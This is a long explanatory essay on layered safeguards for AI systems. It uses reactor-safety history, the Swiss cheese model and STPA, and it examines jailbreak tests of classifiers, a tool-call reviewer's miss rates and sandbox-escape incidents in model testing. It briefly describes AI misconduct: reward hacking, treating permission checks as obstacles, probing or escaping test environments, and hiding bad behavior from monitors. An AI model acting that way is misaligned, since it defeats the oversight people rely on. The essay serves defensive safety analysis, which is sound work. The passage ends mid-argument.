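# Redundant safeguards in AI systems and whether designers can plan for failures they have not foreseen

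## Safeguards in layers and the kinds of failure nobody foresaw

Companies that build large AI models use several safeguards at once. A safeguard, or layer, is one measure meant to prevent, detect or limit harm from an AI system. Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, run its programs in a sandbox (an isolated environment meant to keep a program away from outside systems), and keep tools for shutting it down. Engineers call this approach defense in depth, in which a harm happens only if every safeguard against it fails. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, note that OpenAI lists it among its core safety principles and that Google DeepMind invokes it as a defense against misuse. They contrast it with the field's older hope of finding one technique dependable enough to need no backup.

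Designers usually build each safeguard against a danger they have thought of. It is much less clear whether the safeguards together can also stop a failure that nobody thought of, especially when a system becomes more capable than its designers assumed. Nuclear engineers faced a version of this question decades earlier, and most of the vocabulary for discussing it comes from them.

### Origins in reactor safety

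During the First World War, the French and German armies stopped relying on a single strong front and dug deep systems of connected trenches. In the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Defense in Depth*, the agency's historian, Thomas Wellock, traces the idea from there to Hanford, Washington, where the people responsible for the early plutonium reactors feared an explosive release of radiation. Their "lines of defense" were trained operators, sealed fuel rods, shielding walls, backup cooling and power, and a backup to the backup shutdown system. This "last ditch" device would have destroyed the reactor to save the operators' lives. The phrase "defense in depth" seems to date from 1958, and in 1965 Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, applied it to civilian reactors in a letter to Congress.

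At first the layers were mostly physical walls. A typical water-cooled reactor has four: the fuel material, the metal cladding around it, the boundary of the cooling system, and the containment. But walls need protection too, as the IAEA's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996) explains. The report, by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), therefore describes five levels of defense, each of which comes into play when the one before it fails:

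1. Conservative design and high-quality construction keep the plant in normal operation.
2. Control systems and surveillance catch departures from normal.
3. Engineered safety features control the accidents that the designers planned for.
4. Operators manage accidents worse than those.
5. Off-site emergency services limit the harm once radioactive material has escaped.

The advisory group wrote that nobody can guarantee that a plant will always stay within the range of accidents its designers planned for. Much of levels 4 and 5 exists for accidents outside that range. The group also wrote that having several layers does not justify running the plant with one of them missing.

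Drouin, Wagner and colleagues (2016), in *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth*, reviewed the NRC's documents back to the 1950s and found that they differ on how many layers there are and what counts as one, but are much more consistent about the purpose, which is to make up for incomplete knowledge.

### The Swiss cheese model

Outside the nuclear industry, the idea is best known through an image of Swiss cheese. In *Human error*, an article for medical readers, the psychologist James Reason (2000) depicted each safeguard as a slice and each weakness in it as a hole. One hole rarely matters, because the next slice covers it. An accident happens when the holes in many slices briefly line up and let a hazard reach the victim. Reason added that these holes, unlike those in real cheese, keep opening, closing and moving.

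The model comes directly from reactor safety. In *Good and bad reasons*, Larouzee and Le Coze (2020) trace its first version to a pub in 1987, where the nuclear engineer John Wreathall drew overlapping planes on a paper napkin and Reason added the holes. Rob Lee suggested the cheese image some years later.

Reason traced the holes to active failures and latent conditions. Active failures are the slips, mistakes and rule violations of people in direct contact with the system, such as the Chernobyl operators who switched off one safety system after another. Latent conditions are weaknesses that designers, builders and managers left behind, sometimes years before, such as an alarm that nobody trusts or a procedure that nobody can follow. He thought the specific forms of active failures were often hard to foresee, but that people could find and repair latent conditions before anything went wrong.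 This is probably the most useful part of the model for planning against unforeseen failures, because a designer who cannot predict what will set off an accident may still be able to find the weakness that would allow it.

In Reason and Wreathall's version of the Swiss cheese model, the first planes stand for decisions by designers and senior managers. A bad decision there, such as skimping on maintenance, weakens the defenses further along. The familiar drawing hides some of this, and someone who sees only the cheese slices may assume that the holes arise independently. Larouzee and Le Coze defend the model, partly because its roots are in whole organizations rather than single errors, though they report that critics have called it simplistic and too general.

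### A coding agent that installs packages

Three principles govern how engineers choose layers. *How the NRC Uses a Defense-in-Depth Approach Today to Protect the Public* (Drouin, 2016) illustrates them with pumps. Redundancy means having several pumps for the same job. Independence means giving them separate pipes and rooms. Diversity means driving some with electric motors and others with steam, so that a fault that affects only electric motors leaves the steam pumps running.

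The same choices arise with a coding agent, an AI model that writes and runs software for a user. Suppose the agent is allowed to install packages, ready-made code that programmers share through public registries. Installing one usually means running a stranger's code. A bad package might copy passwords or delete files, and the agent might pick it by mistake. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026) recommends that a deployed agent have input filters, limits on its tools, screening of its outputs, a sandbox, monitoring of its full sequence of actions, and points where it needs human approval.

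Some of these safeguards are barriers, which act before an action takes effect. A permission check refuses any package that is not on an approved list. A network block around the sandbox keeps installed code from sending anything out. A monitor is a program or person that watches the running system and raises an alert when something looks wrong, such as the agent reading files unrelated to its task. After an alert, the system needs a fallback to revert to, perhaps the last clean copy of the machine with installation switched off.

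An alert helps only if it arrives in time and reaches someone or something able to act on it. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), which covers systems that plan with a learned model of their surroundings, counts a set of safeguards as an architecture only if its alerts meet this condition. A monitor that flags a password theft an hour later, in an inbox that nobody reads, does not limit the harm.

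Safeguards can also break, and fail-safe design means deciding in advance what happens when they do. If the server that holds the approved list goes down, a fail-safe permission check refuses every installation, while a check built the other way allows them all. The fail-safe check also stops the agent's work whenever the server is down, and someone on a deadline will be tempted to make it allow installations instead.

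The approved list and the network block are redundant against password theft, because either could stop it alone. They are also diverse, because the list depends on the package's identity and the block on where data may go. Two copies of one filter would be redundant but not diverse. *Towards Safe World Models* recommends safeguards with partly separate observations, models and authority, so that one corrupted component does not defeat every layer. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) reports that some practitioners mistake a single layer for a stack. It calls such a layer a "donut" and, when the model gets more safety training, a donut with sprinkles. The paper also advises against using a model to guard itself, which makes sense if whatever misleads the model is likely to mislead a copy of it.

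### The multiplication rule

The case for layers rests on a short piece of arithmetic. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which complains that everyone recommends layers and nobody says what one is worth, states it for attacks; it holds for accidents too. If safeguard $i$ misses a given harm with probability $m_i$, and the safeguards fail independently, the harm gets through all $n$ of them with probability

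$$P = m_1 \times m_2 \times \cdots \times m_n$$

Dung and Mai give an example in which one good safeguard fails 1 time in 100, so the chance of harm is 1 in 100. They then replace it with ten poor safeguards that each fail 1 time in 10. Two of these match the good one, since 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/100. All ten fail together with probability $(1/10)^{10}$, or 1 in 10 billion, which makes harm 100 million times less likely than with the single good safeguard.

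No one could confirm a failure rate of 1 in 10 billion by testing the whole system, but a few dozen trials are enough to detect a rate of 1 in 10. According to the IAEA report, one practical benefit of independent levels is that each component needs only moderate reliability, so engineers can estimate its failure rate from past experience.

The result depends heavily on the safeguards failing independently. Dung and Mai point out that if the ten safeguards always fail together, the chance of harm returns to 1 in 10, ten times worse than with the one good safeguard. A common-cause failure, in which one fault, event or false assumption disables several safeguards together, moves a real system some way towards that case.

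Each safeguard must also be able to stop the harm in question by itself, which is a less obvious condition. Many of the layers around AI agents do not meet it. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) describes them as complements, each aimed at a different failure, and warns that guardrails on an agent's actions cannot fully undo corruption of the information it took in earlier. Such layers may all be worth having, but multiplying their failure rates as if each were a backup for the others would overstate the protection they give. A filter for abusive language does not stop password theft, so its failure rate for that harm is 1, and a system with six layers may have only two that work against any particular harm.

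### Four things "unforeseen" can mean

Every $m_i$ is a miss rate over some set of cases, and designers can measure it only over cases that somebody thought to try. One statement that Drouin and colleagues collected is that risk information gives insight into known uncertainties but none into unknowns. Whether safeguards catch an unforeseen failure therefore depends largely on what exactly the designers failed to foresee, and whether a general safeguard, one that limits what a system can do or reach regardless of the cause, would still apply.

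In the mildest case, designers know the failure but not its rate. Drouin and colleagues give the example of fire in a reactor, which designers expect, though they don't know how large it will be or what it will do to the equipment. The makers of the coding agent likewise know that it will sometimes choose the wrong package, but they may not know whether that will happen in one installation in twenty or one in five thousand. General safeguards can handle this kind of failure, but designers don't know how much margin to build in. If they guess badly, the result is more harm than expected rather than a new kind of harm.

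Designers may also know what harm they want to prevent but miss some of the ways it could happen. Everyone involved with the coding agent wants to keep passwords from leaking, but their list of ways a leak might happen is incomplete. A safeguard tied to one listed route does nothing against a leak by an unlisted one. A network block could still work, because stolen data has to leave the machine however the theft began. Reactor containment follows the same logic, and an older formulation in the NRC literature calls for barriers against the escape of radioactive material "from whatever cause".

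Other unforeseen failures occur when known parts combine in a new way. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a relief valve stuck open while the instruments showed it closed. Operators trusted the instruments and made matters worse, and the core melted. Engineers knew that valves stick, instruments give false readings and operators make mistakes, but according to Drouin and colleagues, the combination was completely unexpected. The containment still prevented a significant release of radioactive material. For the coding agent, an example would be a monitor that reads the activity log once an hour and a cleanup program that empties the log every half hour to save space. Each works as designed, but the monitor misses half of what happened. A general safeguard can stop this kind of failure as long as it is outside the combination, which is true of the network block but not the monitor.

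Three Mile Island is good evidence that a safeguard can work against a sequence of events its designers never imagined. But the harm was familiar, and a reactor has only one kind of thing to contain, radioactive material. An AI system can do damage through text, code or advice, which it also uses to do useful work, so a barrier that blocked all of them would block the useful work too.

This matters most for a kind of harm that nobody had named. No filter is designed to detect it, no monitor has a threshold for it, and a person who saw it might not recognize it as harm. A general safeguard could still stop it by luck, if the harm required something the safeguard withholds for other reasons, such as a network connection or more running time. People are the other defense. The IAEA report observes that a person with enough time and information can react constructively to situations that nobody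 could plan for completely. Reactor accidents often allow that time, because most develop slowly between the first fault and severe damage, but software failures may develop faster.

### Emergent failure and five views of it

An emergent failure is harmful behavior that nobody designed and that nobody saw in the system's parts or its less capable predecessors. Some emergent failures are unforeseen, but researchers might predict one before it appears, and an ordinary programming error can surprise everyone without being emergent.

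Such failures have three sources. The first is scale, because a larger model, or one with more training, may gain abilities that earlier models lacked, including some that its safeguards were not built to handle. Dung and Mai list a related way for safety techniques to fail, which is that some may work only up to a certain level of capability. The second source is generalization from training, when a model carries a habit into situations its trainers did not have in mind. A coding agent rewarded whenever its tests pass may learn to make the tests pass rather than write correct code, which is a case of reward hacking (earning reward in a way the task's designers did not intend). It may then treat a permission check as something to get past too. The third source is interaction between agents, when each behaves acceptably alone but the group does something that no member would have done.

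People disagree about how to handle failures nobody foresaw, and their views fall into roughly five camps. Advocates of stacked barriers hold that enough independent barriers will stop even an unpredicted failure, because a good barrier works regardless of the cause. Advocates of anticipation prefer to find failures through analysis and testing before the system runs, and believe that somebody could have looked for most of the failures that surprise us. Those who favor monitoring, fallback and recovery expect surprises anyway, and want systems that detect trouble early and switch to a safer state. Followers of Charles Perrow, who used the term "normal accident" for an accident that arises from the structure of a complex, tightly coupled system, argue that each added safeguard makes the system more complex and can itself cause accidents. The most pessimistic camp holds that safeguards work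 only against systems about as capable as their designers assumed, and will fail against much more capable ones.

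## The case for stacking independent barriers

Most developers of the largest AI models assume that any safeguard they build will sometimes fail. OpenAI writes in *How we think about safety and alignment* that probably no single measure will be the solution, and it says its layered approach comes from aerospace, nuclear power and autonomous vehicles. It also does not expect theory alone to predict every future problem, so the layers have to cover for unforeseen problems as well as known flaws.

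*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, proposes a similar design that combines safeguards trained into a model with safeguards built around it. The first line of defense against misalignment, in which a model knowingly acts against its developer's intent, is to train the model not to do so. The second line assumes that this training failed, so it treats the model as an untrusted insider and limits what it can access, whatever its motives.

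Good evidence suggests that single safeguards are weak. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts, notes progress on systems with several effective layers, but finds that attackers still get past developers' safeguards at a high rate. It also cautions that some safeguards have much less of a real-world track record than others.

Advocates of stacking don't usually claim that enough barriers will prevent every failure. Shah and colleagues assume what they call approximate continuity, meaning that general capabilities will not leap ahead without a comparable leap in computing power or research effort. They think a major unforeseen problem would be very likely if AI went in one step from today's chatbots to a system that could replace all human economic activity. Their barriers are meant for the next several steps in capability, with new tests at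 each one. Dung and Mai add that developers should keep some safety methods in reserve in case conditions change.

### From the request to the answer

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to add a chart to a sales report, and the agent decides it needs a charting package the project does not yet use. Up to eight barriers may stand between that request and harm to somebody outside the machine. Few products have all eight, and companies arrange them differently.

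The innermost barrier is trained refusal. Developers reward the model during training for declining harmful requests, so it can judge a request using the whole conversation, with no separate program and almost no delay. It sometimes also declines harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. In this case the user wants a chart, so there is nothing to decline, and refusal training won't help if the package is malicious and the model doesn't detect it. Developers would ideally remove dangerous abilities altogether, but Shah and colleagues report that this has so far proved elusive and may also damage useful abilities.

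An input classifier is a separate model, often a smaller one, that checks each user message and blocks those it classifies as harmful. This takes some extra computing for every message, and a few innocent users get a refusal. Because the classifier runs before the answer exists, it cannot catch a harmless-looking message that leads to a harmful reply.

The system prompt is text that the developer places ahead of the conversation, such as an instruction to stay inside the project folder. It makes some behavior less likely but doesn't inspect or block anything. It also adds a little text to process and may make the model too cautious. The wording seems to matter. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tells outside testers to write "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". If somebody has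 misconfigured the network, the instruction still applies, but the claim is false and may confuse the model about whether its surroundings are real.

Some evidence suggests that system prompts can have a large effect. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) describes preliminary experiments in which the company's production prompt and harness (the software that connects a model to its tools) cut the tendency to break into out-of-scope systems to less than 1% of its level with plain research prompts. But OpenAI changed the prompt and the harness together, so it is unclear how much of the reduction came from the prompt.

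An output classifier scores the answer token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one) as the model produces it, and can cut it off partway. This adds little delay because nobody has to wait for the full answer. A classifier that receives only the answer has trouble when the meaning depends on the question. An output classifier also covers only the subjects its developers trained it on, which do not include a command to install a charting package.

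### Tests of Anthropic's classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes an input and an output classifier that Anthropic built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden subjects. A model without safety training generated example conversations from the list, and the researchers trained the classifiers on them. They can adapt the classifiers to a new danger by changing the list and retraining, but only after someone has identified the danger.

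Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets past the safeguards on nearly every question in a field. The attackers had ten forbidden questions, a description of the system's architecture, and feedback on their first attempts. Shah and colleagues recommend giving testers advantages like these because a real attacker may put in far more effort. After an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), no one had submitted a jailbreak that drew answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give.

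The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for a product. Sharma and colleagues then built a version with smaller classifiers and a list limited to chemical weapons. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. It blocked about 95% of automated attacks in a test that included unfamiliar types, while the same model without classifiers blocked 14%. At the start of 2025, the prototype had withstood thousands of hours of human attack, but the human attackers had not tested the newer version, which customers could have tolerated.

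The same paper has a rare direct measurement of what each layer adds. The researchers ran a random sample of the attackers' prompts against systems with more and more safeguards. A model with no safety training gave a harmful answer about 16% of the time. Adding refusal training reduced this to about 14%, adding an input classifier reduced it to 2%, and adding an output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. The starting figure is low, probably because the attackers had already changed the meaning of many questions to get past the classifiers. Still, the output classifier in this test stopped about three quarters of what the other layers had let through.

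One submission at first looked like a universal jailbreak. The output classifier had correctly flagged the answer as harmful, but the barrier failed because the surrounding software kept delivering text, up to 128 tokens, after the flag.

A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that separate input and output classifiers missed harm that shows only when the question and answer are read together. They replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier" that scores the answer alongside the question. This took more compute, so they added a smaller classifier that screens exchanges first and passes only suspicious ones to the larger classifier.

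In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers that the main model computes internally as it writes. Because those numbers already exist, the probe adds almost no computation. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a full classifier, and the system then decides using a weighted average of both scores. Since the probe only sends traffic on for a second check, it can be oversensitive without refusing anyone. The probe and the classifier also use different information, and their scores were less closely correlated than those of two ordinary classifiers.

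| System | Computing cost, older pair = 100 | Serious flaws found | Attack queries | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older input and output pair | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one serious flaw, defined as an attack that got usefully detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Nobody found an attack that worked on all eight.

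The savings in computation are large and convincing, although the 40-fold reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report is relative to the exchange classifier. The reduction is about 28-fold relative to the older pair. The gains in strength are harder to judge because the counts are small. At the older pair's rate, testers would have found about four serious flaws in 198,000 queries, so finding only one could be luck. The three newer systems together had 8 flaws, compared with about 19 expected at the old rate. That is better evidence of a real improvement, but the target questions and rewards also changed between tests.

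Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but they also measured a rate of only 0.073% for the older type of system with its threshold reset. They acknowledge that experts working outside the reward program, with a lot of effort and automated tools, found universal jailbreaks for the version with a small classifier in front of a large one. Even so, the work supports the case for stacking fairly well, because imperfect layers made attacks much harder, with drawbacks that a company can accept.

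### From the answer to the action

None of this has affected the charting package, because the conversation contains no forbidden information. The agent now issues a tool call, a structured request to run a command, and from here on the barriers apply to its actions.

Permissions are usually the first barrier. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, fixed rules let the agent read and search files freely, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In auto mode it can also edit files inside the project folder, because the user can review and undo those changes. Checking a call against a list takes almost no time, but a list can't distinguish a sensible use of a permitted command from a harmful one, and people tend to make their lists too broad. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written standing approvals for shell commands, many broad enough to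 let nearly anything run.

Claude Code used to ask the user for approval before any action that no rule covered, and users approved 97% of these prompts. Most of the commands were probably harmless, but a rate that high suggests that many people had stopped reading. Anthropic's alternative is to have a second model review the agent's tool calls. The reviewer receives these calls and the user's messages, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to approve a call. It also does not receive the files and web pages that the agent has read, so instructions planted in them cannot reach it directly.

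By default, the reviewer is allowed to approve packages that the project already declares. The charting package is new, so the reviewer has to judge whether a request for a chart covers installing it. It cannot tell whether the agent found the package's name in trustworthy documentation or made it up, because it never receives the material that would show this. Anthropic accepts this limitation because withholding that material helps protect the reviewer from planted instructions.

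In the first of the review's two stages, a quick filter, tuned to block when in doubt, makes a yes-or-no decision on each call. Only the calls it flags get a slower review with written reasoning. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the quick filter alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5%, while the two stages together wrongly blocked 0.4%. The two stages also missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, a sample so small that the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. The company has since stopped letting the reviewer approve one category of action, sending code or secrets to an outside party. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

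Agents take many actions, so even a wrongful-block rate of 0.4% can often interrupt their work. If errors were independent, a session with 200 reviewed calls would have about a 55% chance of at least one wrongful block. Anthropic therefore lets the session continue after a block. The agent gets the reason and can try a safer approach, and a person has to step in after three blocks in a row or twenty in total.

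Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the reviewer with human approval. The company hired 1,053 testers for a coding task and, partway through, replaced one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands and the reviewer stopped 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic sells this product and ran the study, and the testers had none of their own work at stake, so 13.6% may understate how often careful users would stop such commands, but the gap is too wide for that to explain all of it.

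The study also shows that a person might add little as an extra layer. The human testers stopped only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the reviewer let through.

The reviewer can also be improved. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked it with synthetic cases, and its miss rate on them fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. On attacks Apollo had held back for a second test, the stronger version caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Anthropic warns that review may slightly increase cost and delay, and still recommends running the agent in an isolated environment.

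Another weakness comes from judging actions individually. In July 2026, OpenAI paused internal use of a model built for long tasks after a series of incidents. It concluded that safeguards must also assess where a sequence of actions is leading, since each step can look acceptable by itself. Monitors can follow a whole session, so this is mostly a job for them.

If the reviewer approves the installation, the package runs inside the sandbox. The sandbox only limits what malicious code in the package can reach and does not evaluate the code. The main drawback is inconvenience. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but high-maintenance, since somebody has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. The sandbox does not protect anything inside it, including the user's project if the agent is working on the original copy.

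The network block is the outermost barrier. In its simplest form, it refuses any outgoing connection whose destination is not on an approved list. The check takes very little time, but it stops legitimate work whenever the agent needs an unlisted site. A simple block also doesn't examine the data sent over an approved connection, and it may not cover an internal service that has its own connection to the outside.

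### Stopping a failure whatever its cause

The network block is the best argument that barriers help against unforeseen failures. It works here as it did against password theft, by stopping connections to unlisted destinations, whether the charting package contains malicious code, the agent has misread its instructions, or the agent is pursuing a goal its developers never imagined.

To write a list of permitted destinations, designers only need to know what the agent requires for its work. That is much easier than thinking of the dangers in advance, which a list of forbidden things requires, and the permitted list blocks anything nobody thought of by default. In 2026 Anthropic set its computing clusters to refuse all outbound traffic unless a rule permits it.

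Anthropic applies similar reasoning to tool calls. It lists four reasons an agent might do something dangerous: it is overeager to finish the task, it makes an honest mistake, it follows instructions that an attacker planted, or it has a goal of its own. The reviewer responds to all four by blocking the action. I find this reasoning less convincing for a reviewer than for a network block.

The reviewer can block only the actions it recognizes as dangerous. Anthropic tuned it on overeager behavior and honest mistakes because the company had real examples of both.

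Barriers that interpret content let more useful work through, but they depend on somebody having described the harm. A network block needs no such description, but it also stops a good deal of useful work because it doesn't interpret content. Designers can stack the two, using cruder barriers such as network blocks around the few things an agent should never reach and barriers that interpret content for everyday work.

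The argument has two limits. A network block does not prevent harm from the agent's own answer, such as a chart with wrong figures. The block may also fail, because it is software and may contain flaws. Advocates of stacking address the second problem by adding another barrier behind the first.

### Where the production barriers are missing

Developers often test and train their newest models without many of these barriers. Before a release, they need to know what a model could do for someone who got past its safeguards, and they couldn't find out if a classifier blocked every dangerous task. For this reason, OpenAI tests hacking ability without the production classifiers. Anthropic also reduces the safeguards for outside evaluators and for some early partners who do defensive security work.

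Shah and colleagues warn that if a monitor's verdict affects the model's reward during training, the model may learn to hide bad behavior rather than stop it.

In the OpenAI tests that led to the July 2026 incident, the models ran without the company's deployed cyber safeguards, production system prompts or tool-call review, so containment depended mostly on the test environment. Such tests also put unusual strain on the environment because, as Anthropic points out, they favor persistence and creativity in working around obstacles, and evaluators run them many thousands of times. Even if a sandbox had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on each run, the chance of at least one failure in 5,000 independent runs would be about 39%.

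After its own incidents, Anthropic concluded that it had been relying largely on a single layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment. It has since added a classifier that monitors for a model aggressively probing the environment, trying to escape it, or unexpectedly gaining internet access. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This is stricter than the reviewer in Claude Code, which lets the agent try again. The stricter response makes sense because a second escape attempt could do much more harm than losing a test run. Anthropic built a modified version for training environments to avoid rewarding models for evading the classifier.

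OpenAI has concentrated on the environment. Its new design requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines, which imitate separate computers and restrict access to the real one underneath. Two separate layers of network isolation surround that code, one at the sandbox and one in the wider computing cluster's infrastructure. If the sandbox's controls fail, the cluster's controls should still block the connection.

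A second layer adds little if breaking the first gives a program control over both. OpenAI's plan therefore includes technical controls to stop workloads and compromised services from changing their own network boundaries. The company is also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that these workloads can still reach, so that none provides a less protected way out. It wants the design to hold even if a program takes over an entire cluster. That goal does not settle whether the two layers share weaknesses. High-risk workloads lose all direct and indirect internet access except through a service that supplies cached pages, and other research projects can fetch live pages only with case-by-case approval.

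## The case for anticipating failures before the system runs

Advocates of anticipation want designers to put most of their effort into decisions made before the system runs, such as blocking a coding agent's access to unlisted sites. They think a disciplined method turns up much of what brainstorming misses, and that designers can often rule out a kind of harm without knowing how it would come about. They don't claim that anyone can imagine every accident.

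*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) points out that a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without predicting every cause of sinking. The paper disputes Perrow's view that some accidents are inevitable. It accepts that people usually can't predict every accident in a complex system, but holds that careful analysis of hazards can prevent whole classes of them. It also ranks redundancy and protection systems among the least effective and most costly ways to make a system safe. Removing the hazard is better, which for the coding agent could mean keeping real passwords off its machine so that a malicious package can't steal them.

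### Component faults and unsafe states

The traditional method is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). Engineers list each component, each way it could fail, and how that failure would affect the rest of the system. Many teams also score every entry from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the three scores to decide what to fix first. For a coding agent that installs packages, one entry would be the server that holds the list of approved packages. To complete that entry, engineers would have to work out what happens when the server goes down, including whether the permission check is fail-safe, meaning that it blocks installation when it can't read the list.

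FMEA is good at finding parts that break, but accidents can also happen when every part works. The hourly monitor and the cleanup program that empties its log too soon both work as designed, so an FMEA is unlikely to list either as a fault. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) call this kind of accident a system failure, and the Ariane 5 rocket explosion and the CrowdStrike software outage are among their examples.

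In the early 2000s, the engineer Nancy Leveson proposed a model in which an accident happens when the controls on a system fail to keep it within safe limits, whether or not a part has broken. She and a colleague, Thomas, then used the model to build a method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), as *From Silos to Systems* (2024) recounts. Analysts who use STPA start from a harm and work backwards to the limits that must hold to prevent it, whatever the cause.

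### STPA on a coding agent

The analysts first name the losses, the outcomes they want to prevent. For the coding agent, these might be a stranger obtaining the user's passwords, the user losing work, or the agent damaging someone else's computer.

The designers then look for hazards. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. A stolen password is a loss, and it depends partly on a thief, whom the designers can't control. The hazard is that unvetted code can both read live passwords and send data out, which the designers can prevent. Other hazards would be that unvetted code can write to the only copy of the user's files, and that the machine can send commands to computers unrelated to the task.

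Each hazard, turned around, gives a constraint:

- Unvetted code must never have live passwords and an outside connection at the same time.
- Before any installation, there must be a copy of the project that the agent cannot alter.
- The agent's machine must not connect to any computer that its task does not require.

None of the constraints refers to a cause. Designers can satisfy the first one by taking away either the passwords or the connection.

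Next, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of which people and components give commands, which carry them out, and what information comes back. The user instructs the agent, the agent commands the package installer, and the installer changes the machine. A reviewing model can block the agent's commands, and an administrator maintains the lists of permitted packages and sites. The diagram includes people because their decisions can also break a constraint.

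For every command in the diagram, the analysts consider four ways it could be unsafe and look for a check on each unsafe control action they find.

| How the command goes wrong | Unsafe control action | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody gives it when it is dangerous | The agent installs an unvetted package on a machine that holds live passwords and has a connection | The installer scans for live passwords and cuts the connection if it finds any |
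| Nobody gives it when the system needs it | The agent does not update a package with a known security flaw | A nightly program compares installed versions with public lists of flaws and alerts the project's owner |
| It comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The agent installs a package before the backup copy is complete | The installer will not start without a receipt from the backup system |
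| It lasts too long or stops too soon | Permission to use a download site outlasts the task that needed it | The network block deletes the permission when the task ends |

All four checks run outside the agent, so they don't depend on its cooperation, and engineers can test each one separately.

Finally, the analysts ask why each unsafe action might happen, and why a safe command might not take effect. They would probably catch the flaw in the hourly monitor here, because tracing the information that reaches it would show that the cleanup program removes half. They would also examine the reviewer in Claude Code, which tended to miss dangerous actions because it misjudged whether the user had agreed to them. In STPA, that is a control problem caused by wrong information about the user's consent, so the analysts would look for a better source of that information or take away the reviewer's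 power to approve such actions.

Some evidence suggests that STPA finds things other methods miss. Bloomfield and Rushby cite work by Jatho and colleagues, who applied it to a system that monitors drug prescriptions and to face recognition in criminal justice, and found previously unrecognized hazards in both. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied it to a published sketch of a safety argument for controlling an AI model and found causes that less structured analysis may miss. Mylius also noted that none of the leading AI companies described in detail a structured way of identifying hazards. These results don't show how many accidents the analysis would prevent.

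Another problem is that AI agents, unlike valves and pumps, have no short list of commands. An agent with a command line can do nearly anything the computer can do. Analysts can group its actions by effect, such as reading, writing, sending and spending, but the analysis is then coarser and only as complete as the list of effects.

### Harms that are not on the list

Planning by constraint can guard against a listed harm even when it arises in a way nobody imagined, but a harm that nobody listed has no constraint.

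Suppose thousands of coding agents at different companies all come to prefer the same obscure charting package, which one volunteer maintains. A great deal of software now depends on that volunteer, whose next mistake could break all of it at once. Yet no passwords have leaked, nobody has lost any files, and every check in the table passes. An analyst who examined a single agent would have had little reason to list this dependence as a loss.

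Bloomfield and Rushby think systems often fail because analysts draw the system's boundary too narrowly, studying the machine and its immediate users but overlooking the wider social setting. They expect AI to make this harder, since abilities such as natural language embed it more deeply in that setting than its designers may anticipate. A wider boundary would help with the charting package, but analysts still have to set a limit on what they study.

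People may also disagree about what belongs on the list. *From Silos to Systems* points out that engineers have traditionally used STPA where everyone agrees on what is unsafe, such as a plane crash, but people dispute what counts as harm from AI, and it often depends on context. The analysts could name a broader loss, such as "any effect outside the project that the user did not want". This covers many more surprises, but checking for it requires judging what the user wanted, and Anthropic's reviewer made most of its mistakes in that judgment.

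### Safety cases and defeaters

Someone still has to decide whether these constraints and checks make the system safe enough to use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. This written argument consists of claims, evidence, and the reasoning that connects them.

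The main claim for the coding agent might be that a package will leak the user's passwords in fewer than one session in a million. The developers could try to support this by testing alone. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. To be 95% confident that the rate is below $p$, they need enough tests to bring that chance down to 5%, which works out at

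$$n \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

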